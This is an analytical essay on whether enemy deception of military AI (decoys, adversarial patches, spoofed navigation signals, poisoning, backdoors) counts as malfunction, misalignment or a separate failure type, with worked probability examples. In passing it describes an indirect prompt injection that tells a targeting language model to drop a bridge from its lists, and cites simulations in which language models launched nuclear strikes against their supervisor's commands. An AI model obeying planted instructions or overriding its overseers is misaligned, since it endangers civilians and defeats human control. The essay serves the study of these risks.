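# Enemy deception of military AI: malfunction, misalignment or a third kind of failure?

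## Malfunction, misalignment and the military route to catastrophe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to detect and identify objects in sensor data and to help choose which ones to attack. Enemy deception is an opponent's deliberate manipulation of the data such a system receives, so that it acts wrongly even though its software and goals are unaltered. An opponent can do this with dummy vehicles, printed patterns that confuse image recognition, or counterfeit radar or radio signals. It is not obvious how to classify a disaster caused this way, because neither of the familiar terms for a machine that goes wrong in writing on AI risk, malfunction and misalignment, clearly fits.

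In a hypothetical case, a state fighting a limited border war guards its capital with an air-defence battery. The battery's software sorts radar echoes into aircraft, missiles and clutter and recommends when to fire. The enemy sends the radar counterfeit echoes with the speed and height of ballistic missiles, timed so that they seem to come from a neutral country next door. The software labels them as missiles and recommends interception. The officer on duty has half a minute to decide, sees nothing wrong on the screen and approves. The interceptors have nothing to hit, and one of them comes down on a town in the neutral country. That country then enters the war on the enemy's side, as the enemy had hoped.

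Investigators find the radar in good repair. The software labelled the echoes as it would label real missiles with the same signature, and its purpose, stopping missiles, was the one its operators had set. The officer followed procedure. The battery fired that night because the enemy set out to make it fire, although one could still blame the designers for building something that a transmitter could fool, or the procedure for allowing only half a minute.

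### Three words for what goes wrong

A malfunction is an unintended failure in which a system does not perform as designed, or its design is inadequate for its task. A system can therefore malfunction while running exactly as its makers built it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The model's accuracy falls, often steeply, when scenes differ from its training data, a weakness that engineers call brittleness. The change that causes the drop may seem irrelevant to a person. Repeated tuning against one test environment can even make a model worse in places that its training data covered but its field tests did not.

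Misalignment is a failure in which an AI system pursues something its developers or operators did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses two definitions. For Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. For Joe Carlsmith, misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". Both definitions place the fault in the system's aims, so a misaligned system could be right about everything in front of it and still do the wrong thing, whereas the desert model is wrong about the vehicles. The nearest thing to a military example is a simulation experiment by Xu and colleagues on twelve language models, in which models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe it in *AI Researchers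 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

Misuse is harm caused by a user who directs a system to a harmful end. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that the system may work perfectly, because the risk comes from what the person wants. According to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. From Tehran's side this is simply use, so calling it misuse presupposes a view of what the product is for. The term does not straightforwardly apply to the invented case, because the battery's user was the officer, who meant the neutral town no harm, and the enemy never operated the battery.

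Usage of "malfunction" and "misalignment" varies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of advanced AI, treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction and calls all other kinds "pure malfunction". Here the two terms are separate, and "malfunction" means roughly what the *Playbook* calls pure malfunction. The *Playbook* addresses enemy deception in a footnote, which mentions adversarial inputs as one way that misalignment or pure malfunction might arise but leaves the details out of scope.

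### From sensor to weapon

Deception can enter as the battery's data move from sensor to launcher. A sensor turns some part of the world into data. A classifier, in modern systems often a neural network trained on labelled examples, labels the data and typically scores how strongly they match the label. Other software combines the labels from several sensors with maps, intelligence reports and a list of available weapons, then recommends what to do. If a person accepts the recommendation, a weapon flies to the chosen point, sometimes steering by its own seeker or by satellite navigation. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who decides. Some weapons can operate without that human decision. For example, the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly includes autonomous targeting, according to Simmons-Edler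 and colleagues.

An opponent with no access to the network can interfere with this chain at two points. It can alter the scene in front of the sensor, for example with a dummy launcher or a false echo, or it can deceive the weapon in flight, whose seeker and navigation receiver are also sensors. It can influence the classifier, the merging software and the officer only through what the sensors pass on.

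An enemy can deceive a military AI system without altering it. An opponent who knows roughly how a classifier works can design a pattern that exploits its weaknesses, and one who plants matching false cues in front of several sensors can make their readings agree when the software merges them. The officer then sees a symbol on a map, which may no longer show what was doubtful about the original echo. Breaking into the network or corrupting the data a system relies on is different, because it alters the system itself. Bresnick and Probasco expect such attacks to become a military strategy in their own right as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data.

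### How far armed forces rely on such systems

Militaries already rely heavily on AI. Project Maven began in 2017 as a tool for American analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that it now combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, and presents a commander with options. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. Before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, working with the language model Claude, generated hundreds of possible targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their exact coordinates, according to Washington Post reporting cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

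*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, puts the American total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and another official says the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Every American regional command uses the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Bresnick and Probasco name Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting their own decision-support systems.

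The strike totals count targets hit while Maven was in use, but not how many of those targets were first picked out by software rather than by an analyst. They are therefore better evidence of pace than of how much judgment has passed from people to software. Pace still matters, because the officer who might notice that an echo looks odd has very little time to do so. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a proposed target is "exceedingly small". Witnesses told Congress in September that a human approval may not amount to human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

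The officer's role may also change. In June 2026 Bloomberg revealed, in a report carried by NDTV, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine lays out how American forces determine what to fire at. Its new chapter on the future describes a move away from systems in which a human initiates actions and towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and not an order. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces do. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. (A separate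 directive governs autonomous weapons and, as Just Security notes, awaits an update.)

Whether the officer had to approve the launch or only monitor it would have mattered in the imaginary battery. An officer who must approve the launch can delay it by hesitating, but one who monitors must intervene to stop it, and half a minute's hesitation lets the interceptors go. The doctrine proposes one check relevant to deception, in which AI may quickly compare target data from several platforms to see whether they corroborate one another. This should catch a single false echo but would be less effective against an enemy who had prepared matching false data for several platforms.

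### The route from a military system to a catastrophe

The question of what to call such a failure is part of an older argument about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe have to explain how a program gains access to physical force. Military automation makes this easier to explain, because people deliberately give the program that access. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) sets out the steps for wars other than those between great powers. Delay is dangerous in war, so commanders field capable systems before anyone has checked them thoroughly. The same pressure leads them to give a system sensitive intelligence, the ability to issue commands and permission to act without approval. A system with unintended goals can then use those powers to pursue them, in a setting where outsiders struggle to see what is happening and nobody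 may be able to shut it down.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that military settings turn alignment failures from inconveniences into existential threats, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) calls a misaligned military AI "an active liability", whereas a broken tool would merely be useless. There is little evidence that current systems would behave this way. Besides the study by Xu and colleagues, Fujimoto and Benz cite one by Rivera and colleagues, who asked five language models to play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most turned to violent or nuclear escalation in rare cases. Those were general-purpose chat models, now several generations old, playing roles assigned by a prompt, and they are very different from a classifier on a radar feed.

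Kempkey and colleagues call their argument speculative and supply much of the case against it. A commander whose survival depends on a weapon may prefer a predictable one to a clever one. Alignment may reduce speed or capability only slightly, in which case war creates no reason to skimp on it. Humans may also keep the power to override the systems they deploy. Each of these possibilities would make the military route to catastrophe less direct.

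Critics of the focus on misalignment reply that a machine can cause a catastrophe without having the wrong goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that some catastrophic pathways do not require technical misalignment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly argues, from an engineering perspective, that pure malfunction would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A targeting system is no more likely to malfunction than one that transcribes archives, but the consequences are worse and there is less time to stop them from spreading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so.

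Two past cases give this reply some support. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but the media accounts that O'Connor summarises blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. None of those causes requires an opponent or an unintended goal. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which had no significant AI on board, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. But neither case is a catastrophe in the sense the argument requires. The *Vincennes* shootdown did not widen the Iran–Iraq war, which ended that year. Ordinary error can kill hundreds of people, but a general war would also require escalation, and accidents have no particular tendency to happen where escalation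 is likely.

An enemy can choose the place. This is the reason to think that deception may be a separate way to the same end. The possibility already appears in the literature, usually as one item in a list. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name misclassification, drift (the gradual loss of accuracy after a system enters service) and adversarial manipulation side by side as ways that AI could drive nuclear escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Geist and Lohn for the worry that adversaries could subvert military decisions made with the help of AI. A place in a list does not make a category, however. The claim that enemy deception deserves one rests on three premises:

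1. An opponent chooses the failure.
2. The system's goals are intact.
3. The remedies differ from those for malfunction and misalignment.

The premise about the opponent is meant to distinguish deception from malfunction. A malfunction occurs at some rate whether or not anyone wants it to, while the false missiles appeared on the night, and from the direction, that suited the enemy. One objection is that a system built for war should withstand an enemy, so a system that can't is inadequately designed, and inadequate design already counts as malfunction. The premise about goals is meant to distinguish deception from misalignment. If the missiles had been real, the battery would have done what its operators wanted. That is harder to be sure of with a trained classifier, which may have learned to respond to a proxy for missiles that an enemy can copy.

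Even if both premises are true, the category may have no practical use. Better testing, sturdier classifiers and more time for the officer might deal with deception just as they deal with ordinary error, in which case a new name would not change what anyone does. The category's practical value therefore depends on the premise about remedies. That premise holds only if a military that diagnosed the battery's failure as a malfunction, or as misalignment, would then spend money on safeguards that the same enemy could get past again.

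## What counts as enemy deception of an AI system

Armies defined deception long before machines could recognize images. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) describes it as misleading an enemy with manipulated, distorted or false evidence so that the enemy reacts against its own interests. In the manual, the target is a human commander with the authority to do what the deceiver wants. Enemy sensors normally just carry the false story to that commander.

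AI complicates this. In a decision-support system, the classifier is still a conduit, although it does much of the interpreting. In a weapon that fires without a human decision, the classifier's label determines what happens, and there is no commander to mislead at that moment. A definition for AI systems therefore has to allow a machine to be the victim. *Deception as Mimicry*, a philosophical paper, provides a precedent from outside military writing. It starts from the way one species gains an advantage by resembling another, and treats intentional deception as one case of something broader. On a theory of that kind, a harmless fly that looks like a wasp deceives a bird, even though neither the fly nor the bird has a plan.

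An opponent deceives an AI system when four conditions hold:

1. The opponent acts on purpose, in order to make the system err.
2. The opponent acts through what the system perceives, by altering the scene in front of its sensors or the signals that reach them.
3. The system's software and goals, including everything it learned in training, stay as its operators left them.
4. The system produces a wrong output that harms the deceived side or bystanders.

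The condition about purpose makes this definition narrower than the mimicry theory. It excludes weather and a farmer's convoy that happens to look like a column of missile launchers.

The condition about software is hard to apply to some systems, because they keep learning from data they collect in service. If such a system labels a dummy tank as real and nobody corrects the label, the picture may enter the next round of training as an example of a tank, in which case the deception has altered the system.

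The condition about harm is easy to meet, and a missile wasted on a balloon would be enough. Harm to bystanders also counts, because they may suffer most. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law of war, imagines an army that makes an enemy system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the system fires at shoppers instead of soldiers.

Here, a system's "beliefs" are the labels and estimates it computes about its surroundings, and its "goals" are what it uses them to work towards, such as stopping missiles. Neither word implies that the system has a mind.

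### How decoys, patches and spoofed signals work

A sensor measures only a few properties of an object. A camera records shape and colour, a heat sensor records temperature, and a radar records how the object reflects radio waves. A decoy is a false object or emission that reproduces the properties a particular sensor measures but can differ from the real thing in every other way. An inflatable tank, for example, has no engine or armour but looks like a real tank in an aerial photograph.

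The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, applies the same idea to radar. It is an expendable craft weighing less than 300 pounds that an aircraft releases in flight. According to its maker, RTX, it duplicates the flight profiles and signatures of American and allied aircraft, so it appears on an air-defence radar as a fighter or bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)* notes that Ukrainian aircraft have carried it in combat since 2023. SlashGear's *Updated US Decoy System Puts Non-Existent Fighter Jets On Enemy Radars* reports that production restarted in July 2026.

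A little probability shows why a good decoy is so hard to beat. When a radar receives a return, the odds that it came from an aircraft and not a decoy are

odds(aircraft : decoy, given the return) = [P(return | aircraft) ÷ P(return | decoy)] × [number of aircraft ÷ number of decoys].

The first bracket measures how many times more likely an aircraft is than a decoy to produce the return. If the decoy is a perfect imitation, this ratio equals 1, and the return carries no information about which is present. With three decoys in the air for every aircraft, the chance that a given return is an aircraft is then 25 percent, and no improvement in the classifier can change it. Only another sensor or outside knowledge can help. A classifier trained on data from a period without decoys may still put the chance of an aircraft near 100 percent, because every such return in its training data came from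 an aircraft.

An adversarial patch instead exploits the way an image classifier learns. The classifier picks up whatever patterns go with each label in its training pictures, including some that mean nothing to a person. An attacker searches for a patch that raises the score of a wrong label, or lowers the score of the right one, while people can still recognise the scene. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, calls this an evasion attack and distinguishes it from attacks on training. The attacker may not need the enemy's model, because a patch developed against one model can also fool another.

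The best-known example is a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed in 2017. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 percent confidence, and still misclassified it when the turtle was turned over or around. Others have used printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition and black and white stickers to mislead a classifier of road signs. Many attacks of this kind have worked only in research settings, which does not establish how well they work in the field. Kwik compares these failures with human error. A soldier is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than on a clear day, for obvious reasons, whereas a model may identify the tractor correctly in a blizzard but fail because of a bumper sticker.

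Spoofing means sending a receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. If an opponent transmits imitations with slightly different timing, the receiver can calculate the wrong position even though its arithmetic is correct. A guided bomb that relies on the receiver then steers to the wrong place. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, and many weapons carry motion sensors that can reveal a sudden jump in the reported position.

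These three techniques overlap. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical deception, which uses decoys and false positions, from technical deception, which uses emissions that mimic real targets. MALD is both, since it is a real object in the sky with a false radar signature.

### Hiding and fabricating

Deception can hide a real target or make a false one appear. The deception scholar Barton Whaley built a typology on this division in 1982. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on disinformation, summarises the typology as six tricks that either hide the real or show the false. Whaley assumed that deception exploits errors of the human mind, but the division also applies to machines. Hiding a target produces a false negative, and fabricating one produces a false positive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives an example of a false negative, in which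 a classifier mistakes a fighter jet for a bird.

An opponent can create false targets and obscure real ones at the same time. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes MALD decoys flying ahead of stealth aircraft such as the F-35. The decoys appear on radar as full-sized aircraft, while the real F-35s appear much smaller than they are.

Fabricating something can prevent a weapon from firing as well as cause it to fire. Kwik considers a system that does not attack when it counts too many civilians near a target. An opponent could protect a tank by making the system register dozens of imaginary civilians nearby. The system would then identify the tank correctly but not attack it.

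When a fabrication draws fire, the deceiver may want the fire to hit the enemy's own troops or civilians, or may not care what it hits. In the Second World War, Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to divert the bombs from military targets and did not want the homes destroyed. A deceiver can therefore cause great harm to bystanders, even its own citizens, without aiming at them.

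### Beliefs, goals and control

Armed forces tend to group deception with other ways of defeating an enemy's AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes what the Chinese military calls "counter-AI warfare". Its troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp the opponent's computers with noise. A commander may not mind which of these works, but naming the failure requires knowing how much of the system was changed: its beliefs, its goals, or who controls it.

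Decoys, patches and spoofed signals cause an AI system to assign a false label or calculate a false position. The system then responds as its operators intended it to respond if that label or position were correct.

Jamming falls short of deception because it drowns out a signal, leaving the receiver with less information but not false information, and the operator can often tell. The MALD family of decoys includes both techniques, since one version, MALD-J, carries a jammer. The effects of jamming and deception can look alike from outside. Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* mentions that electronic warfare in Ukraine causes incoming missiles to miss, and a missile can miss because it has lost its navigation signal or because it has accepted a false one.

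Jamming can also be used to deceive people. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest while German transmitters jammed British radar. According to the U.S. Army manual, the Germans had been jamming the radar sites at the same time every day, and British operators had come to blame the interference on the atmosphere.

Planted instructions change a system's goals, at least for the moment. They work because a language model receives both its operator's orders and the documents it reads as text. For example, a model might read captured messages and draft a list of targets. An enemy message that falsely reports a bridge as already destroyed gives the model a false belief, which is ordinary deception. If the message instead tells the model to leave the bridge off every list, the model may obey even though it has the facts about the bridge right. Security researchers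 call this indirect prompt injection. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) identifies the language models in decision-support systems as a likely object of such attacks. The case meets most of the definition, because the instruction arrives through what the model perceives and nobody has altered the software. But if obeying the instruction counts as a change of goal, the case fails the requirement that the system's goals stay as its operators left them.

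In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, before the system reaches the battlefield. Kwik compares this to slipping a false lesson into a squad's training, so that the soldiers always rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. Their commander notices nothing until the enemy lays a red carpet. Poisoning will give a classifier false beliefs, but it could give a model that chooses actions a different goal.

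In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger. Researchers made one classifier read any handwritten digit as an 8 whenever a single altered pixel appeared in the corner of the image. During an attack, a backdoor trigger can look exactly like an adversarial patch, because both are small marks that cause a large error. But the trigger works only because somebody has already altered the model, so it is not deception in the sense defined here. Investigators who find a strange sticker on a truck might need the model's training records to tell which it is.

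A hacker who seizes a drone through network intrusion can point it anywhere, almost regardless of what its software identifies as a target. An enemy who only deceives the system has much less power. In the imaginary air-defence battery, the enemy chose when and where the false missiles appeared, but the software still had to recommend interception and the officer still had to approve it.

### Three tests

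The definition establishes only which incidents count as enemy deception. Three further questions help determine whether those incidents also count as malfunction or misalignment.

Under the no-opponent test, an error looks like an ordinary malfunction if it would have occurred at about the same rate had no opponent acted. Errors caused by patches would be less common without an opponent. The philosopher David Danks explained in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that the pixel changes that fool a classifier look random but take careful calculation, and the everyday world is unlikely to produce them by chance. A military system, however, works where the other side has the time and the motive to produce them.

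The correct-belief test is whether the system would have acted as its operators intended if it had correctly identified what was in front of it. If so, the fault was not in the system's goals, which counts against calling it misaligned.

The competent-observer test is whether a trained person with the same sensor data would have made the same mistake. If so, the data lacked the information needed to get the answer right. If not, the model failed to use information that was in the data.

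| Case | Same error rate without an opponent? | Right action if it had identified things correctly? | Would a trained person with the same data err too? | What did the opponent change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inflatable tank that a classifier labels as real | No | Yes | Yes, if the dummy is good | Beliefs |
| A truck with a patch that makes a classifier miss it | No | Yes | No | Beliefs |
| A false navigation signal that sends a bomb off course | No | Yes | Yes, without other instruments | Beliefs |
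| Poisoned training data that make a classifier label marked tanks as cars | No | Yes | No | The trained model, and through it beliefs |
| An instruction planted in a document that a language model reads | No | Disputed | Usually not | Goals, at least for the moment |
| Sun glare misread as a missile | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Nothing |

An error similar to the sun-glare case happened in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches after its satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Nobody had arranged the sunlight to deceive the system, so this was a malfunction. The incident also shows how narrow the competent-observer test is, because Petrov drew on his knowledge of how a nuclear war would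 probably start, which was not in the satellite data.

The tests produce the same answers for the poisoned classifier as for the patched truck, so they cannot separate poisoning from deception on their own. Separating them also requires the condition that the software stays as its operators left it.

The planted instruction is labelled "disputed" because the answer depends on what counts as identifying something correctly. The model might have ignored the sentence if it had recognised that an enemy wrote it, so one could say that it had a false belief about who was giving it orders and kept its goals throughout. Someone who calls the case misalignment will reply that a system whose aims change whenever a stranger writes to it never had the intended aims.

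### Why a good decoy and a patch come apart

The inflatable tank and the patched truck both cause errors that would not happen without an opponent and that leave the system's goals intact. The difference is that a trained person would also mistake a good dummy for a tank, but would recognize the patched truck as a truck.

Because of this difference, the claim that enemy deception is a third kind of failure may hold for decoys but not for patches. When a good decoy fools a classifier, it is hard to say what the classifier did wrong, because the decoy produces the same data as the real object and any competent reader of that data would have given the same answer. A patch, by contrast, exploits a flaw peculiar to the model. The photograph plainly shows a truck and the model misses it, so it is natural to call the model inadequate for its task, and such inadequacy is part of the definition of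 malfunction. A spoofed navigation signal belongs with the decoy if the imitation is good enough that nothing in it could have alerted a trained operator.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, classifies deception differently. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies put up inflatable tanks in England to suggest an invasion at Calais. According to the study, German photo analysts mistook them for real tanks because they relied on matching shapes and markings, and "this is the same flaw that dooms AI algorithms". If that is right, decoys and adversarial patches exploit the same weakness, which people share when they have only a photograph. The study also defines an attack on AI as manipulation meant to make a system "malfunction", although it emphasizes that the weakness is not a programmer's mistake.

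The comparison overlooks how much information the pictures contained. From the air, a painted balloon and a tank can look the same, and a German analyst could not have done much better without visiting the site. A photograph of the MIT turtle, however, contains everything a person needs to recognize a turtle. The Belfer study partly concedes this when it says that the balloons had to look like tanks to fool a person, whereas a few stray marks can be enough to fool an AI system. Danks is blunter, writing that ordinary trickery could never make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. Danks has the better argument here, and the two cases belong in separate categories.

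The type of device still doesn't settle whether a deception is more like a decoy or an adversarial patch. A crude dummy that fools a basic classifier but not a soldier is closer to the patch. Real attackers also don't always use calculated patterns. NIST describes a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. What counts as a competent observer also changes with practice. According to Defense One (2025), a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so that pilots had to learn to tell them apart. A decoy that fooled those pilots before the drills might not fool them afterwards.

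Some kinds of data are read only by software. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a small device that imitates the mobile-phone traffic of several invented people, Military Times reports. The device is meant to defeat enemy software that looks for patterns in phone records. No analyst could read millions of such records unaided, so the test has to assume that the imaginary observer has some tools, and the result may depend on which ones.

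A more serious problem is that people are not always the right standard. If a classifier can normally pick out dummies that every human analyst misses, and an enemy finds one that gets past it, it is a weak excuse that a person would have missed it too. A fairer test would be whether any available method could have told the dummy from the real thing using the same data. Applying that test after an incident is harder than asking a few experienced analysts to look at the recording.

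Investigators need a recording to answer even the simpler question, and Danks notes that some systems do part of their processing on the sensor itself and might not keep the original image. The officer in the imaginary battery cannot serve as the trained observer, because the software had already labelled the echoes as missiles by the time the officer saw them. Investigators would have to show the raw echoes to an experienced radar operator who did not know the label. If that operator also saw missiles, a good decoy had fooled the battery. If the operator saw at once that something was wrong, the failure was closer to that of the model that missed the truck.

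## Is a deceived system a malfunctioning system?

Engineers estimate how often a system will malfunction by testing it on a sample of the conditions it will meet in service. If a classifier gets 1 in 1,000 test scenes wrong, and those scenes resemble the ones in the field, it should get about 1 in 1,000 wrong there too. An opponent undermines this reasoning, which is the main argument for distinguishing deception from malfunction. Accidents arise from whatever conditions happen to come up, but an opponent picks the scene, the moment and the place, repeats whatever worked last time, and looks for a new trick once the defender has repaired the old weakness.

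### Average-case and worst-case error

Average-case error is how often a system errs on ordinary inputs:

average-case error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

In this formula x is a scene as the sensor recorded it, f(x) is the label that the classifier assigns to it, and y is the correct label. P is the probability that the two labels differ for a scene picked at random from ordinary conditions. Worst-case error is how often the system errs when someone who wants it to err may first alter the scene:

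worst-case error = P[f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x)]

A(x) is the set of versions of the scene that the opponent could produce without changing the correct label, such as the same truck in different paint or with a sticker on its roof. The set also includes the unaltered scene, so the worst-case error is never lower than the average-case error. It can be much higher, because a scene counts as an error if the classifier gets even one variant wrong, even if it gets thousands of others right.

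Researchers who measure worst-case error in image classifiers usually allow only small changes to the pixel values and use a search program to look for the most damaging one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. The measurement also understates the error if the search misses the most damaging change. Later researchers searched harder and found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Finally, the formula still draws the scene x at random, whereas many attackers can choose their starting point or build the whole scene themselves. An enemy who can choose the truck, the road and the hour may need to find only one combination that the classifier gets wrong.

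Suppose a classifier looks for rocket launchers in drone footage and errs on 1 in 1,000 ordinary scenes. The enemy has captured a drone carrying a copy of the model and wants a paint scheme that makes the classifier mistake launchers for fuel trucks. A scheme picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If the enemy tries 3,000 schemes in simulation, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. A search guided by the model's scores would usually need far fewer attempts. The enemy paints the winning scheme on every launcher. Dust, shadow and awkward angles spoil the effect one time in five, so the classifier misses 80 percent of the launchers.

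If the painted launchers appear in 1 percent of all the scenes that the drones record, the overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 0.009.

That is still under 1 percent. The system's overall accuracy would look respectable even while the drones were missing four launchers out of five. The 80 percent is invented, and the real figure would depend on how well a pattern survives outdoors, but the calculation shows that an average can be a poor measure of performance on scenes an enemy has prepared.

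Every drone that runs the same model would also miss the same launchers, so sending a second one to check would add little. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail. Ordinary errors can have a common cause too, such as fog that blinds a whole squadron, but an enemy can deploy a deception because it expects the squadron to attack.

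An opponent can do a great deal of damage just by choosing which inputs a system sees, without altering them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded ordinary photographs from the web and discarded those that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. The researchers thinned these out so that no single kind of confusion dominated, then picked 80 clear ones by hand. They did the same for 200 categories and got 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a classifier that played no part in the selection, labelled about 2 percent of them correctly, although such classifiers usually label 90 percent or more of standard pictures of the same categories correctly. The researchers estimated that people would get about 90 percent right.

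Both networks are old, and newer models do much better on these photographs. An enemy facing a newer model would filter again for photographs it gets wrong. The experiment also shows that unaltered photographs, like patches, can fool a model the attacker has not studied, so buying classifiers from two suppliers may not protect an army.

Even at equal error rates, errors chosen by an enemy would do more harm than accidental ones. The imaginary air-defence battery might mistake clutter for a missile once a month without consequence, because on most nights the echo would not point to any particular place and an officer would have time to look again. But the counterfeit echoes appeared when and where a mistake would widen the war.

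### The unfit-for-purpose objection

An air-defence battery is meant for use against enemies, who will try to fool it. A weapon that fails when an enemy does so is inadequately designed, and so has malfunctioned, just as an umbrella that leaks in the rain is defective. American policy seems to support this view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

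If the objection is right, the no-opponent test uses the wrong baseline. A weapon's ordinary conditions are wartime conditions, so its average-case error should already include errors the enemy causes. Engineers would then test for decoys just as they test for rain.

Sometimes a designer has to prepare for the same input whether or not an enemy causes it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign does not need stickers computed to fool them. Knocking the sign over would be easier and would work every time, and the wind also knocks signs over. A car that cannot cope with a missing stop sign is badly designed, whether a person or the wind removed it. Similarly, a targeting system that handles fog well may handle a smokescreen well, and its makers would have little excuse if it handled neither.

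Unlike rain, however, an enemy can study the system it is trying to defeat. Gilmer and colleagues explain why this matters by considering which side moves first. If the enemy settles on its decoys before the defender trains a classifier, the defender can photograph them, add the pictures to the training data and measure how often the classifier fails. If the enemy designs its decoys after studying the classifier, retraining the classifier changes which decoys the enemy will build. The defender then has no fixed set of decoys to sample from, so the average-case error that the objection relies on has no stable value.

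The objection is therefore strong when the enemy uses a trick it already has, and weaker when it designs one for a finished system. For example, a classifier was inadequate from the day it entered service if it is fooled by a type of inflatable tank that had already been on sale for ten years.

The objection also needs a limit. If every weapon that some enemy could fool is defective, then every weapon is defective, and so is every soldier. People fall for camouflage and disguises, and Gilmer and colleagues add that a clever opponent may be able to fool classification rules that programmers wrote by hand. A definition of malfunction that covers all of these at all times can't distinguish a malfunctioning system from a working one. The words "realistic and practicable" in the directive set roughly the right kind of limit. A bulletproof vest made to stop pistol rounds is defective if a pistol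 round goes through it, but not if an artillery shell does.

Whether a system is fit for purpose also depends on what it is used for. Companies often assume that a determined attacker could get past their statistical malware detectors, so they use them where attackers have little reason to try or only to help human analysts sort files. Such a detector may be adequate for its job. By the same standard, a classifier that an enemy could fool might be adequate for deciding which drone footage an analyst should watch first but inadequate for recommending that a battery fire within half a minute. In the second case, the failure may be the decision to use the classifier for that task.

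### Are adversarial examples ordinary mistakes?

Machine-learning research contains a technical version of the unfit-for-purpose objection. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples made with tiny changes to an image are to be expected from any classifier that makes ordinary mistakes. Researchers had for some years treated them as a strange, separate phenomenon.

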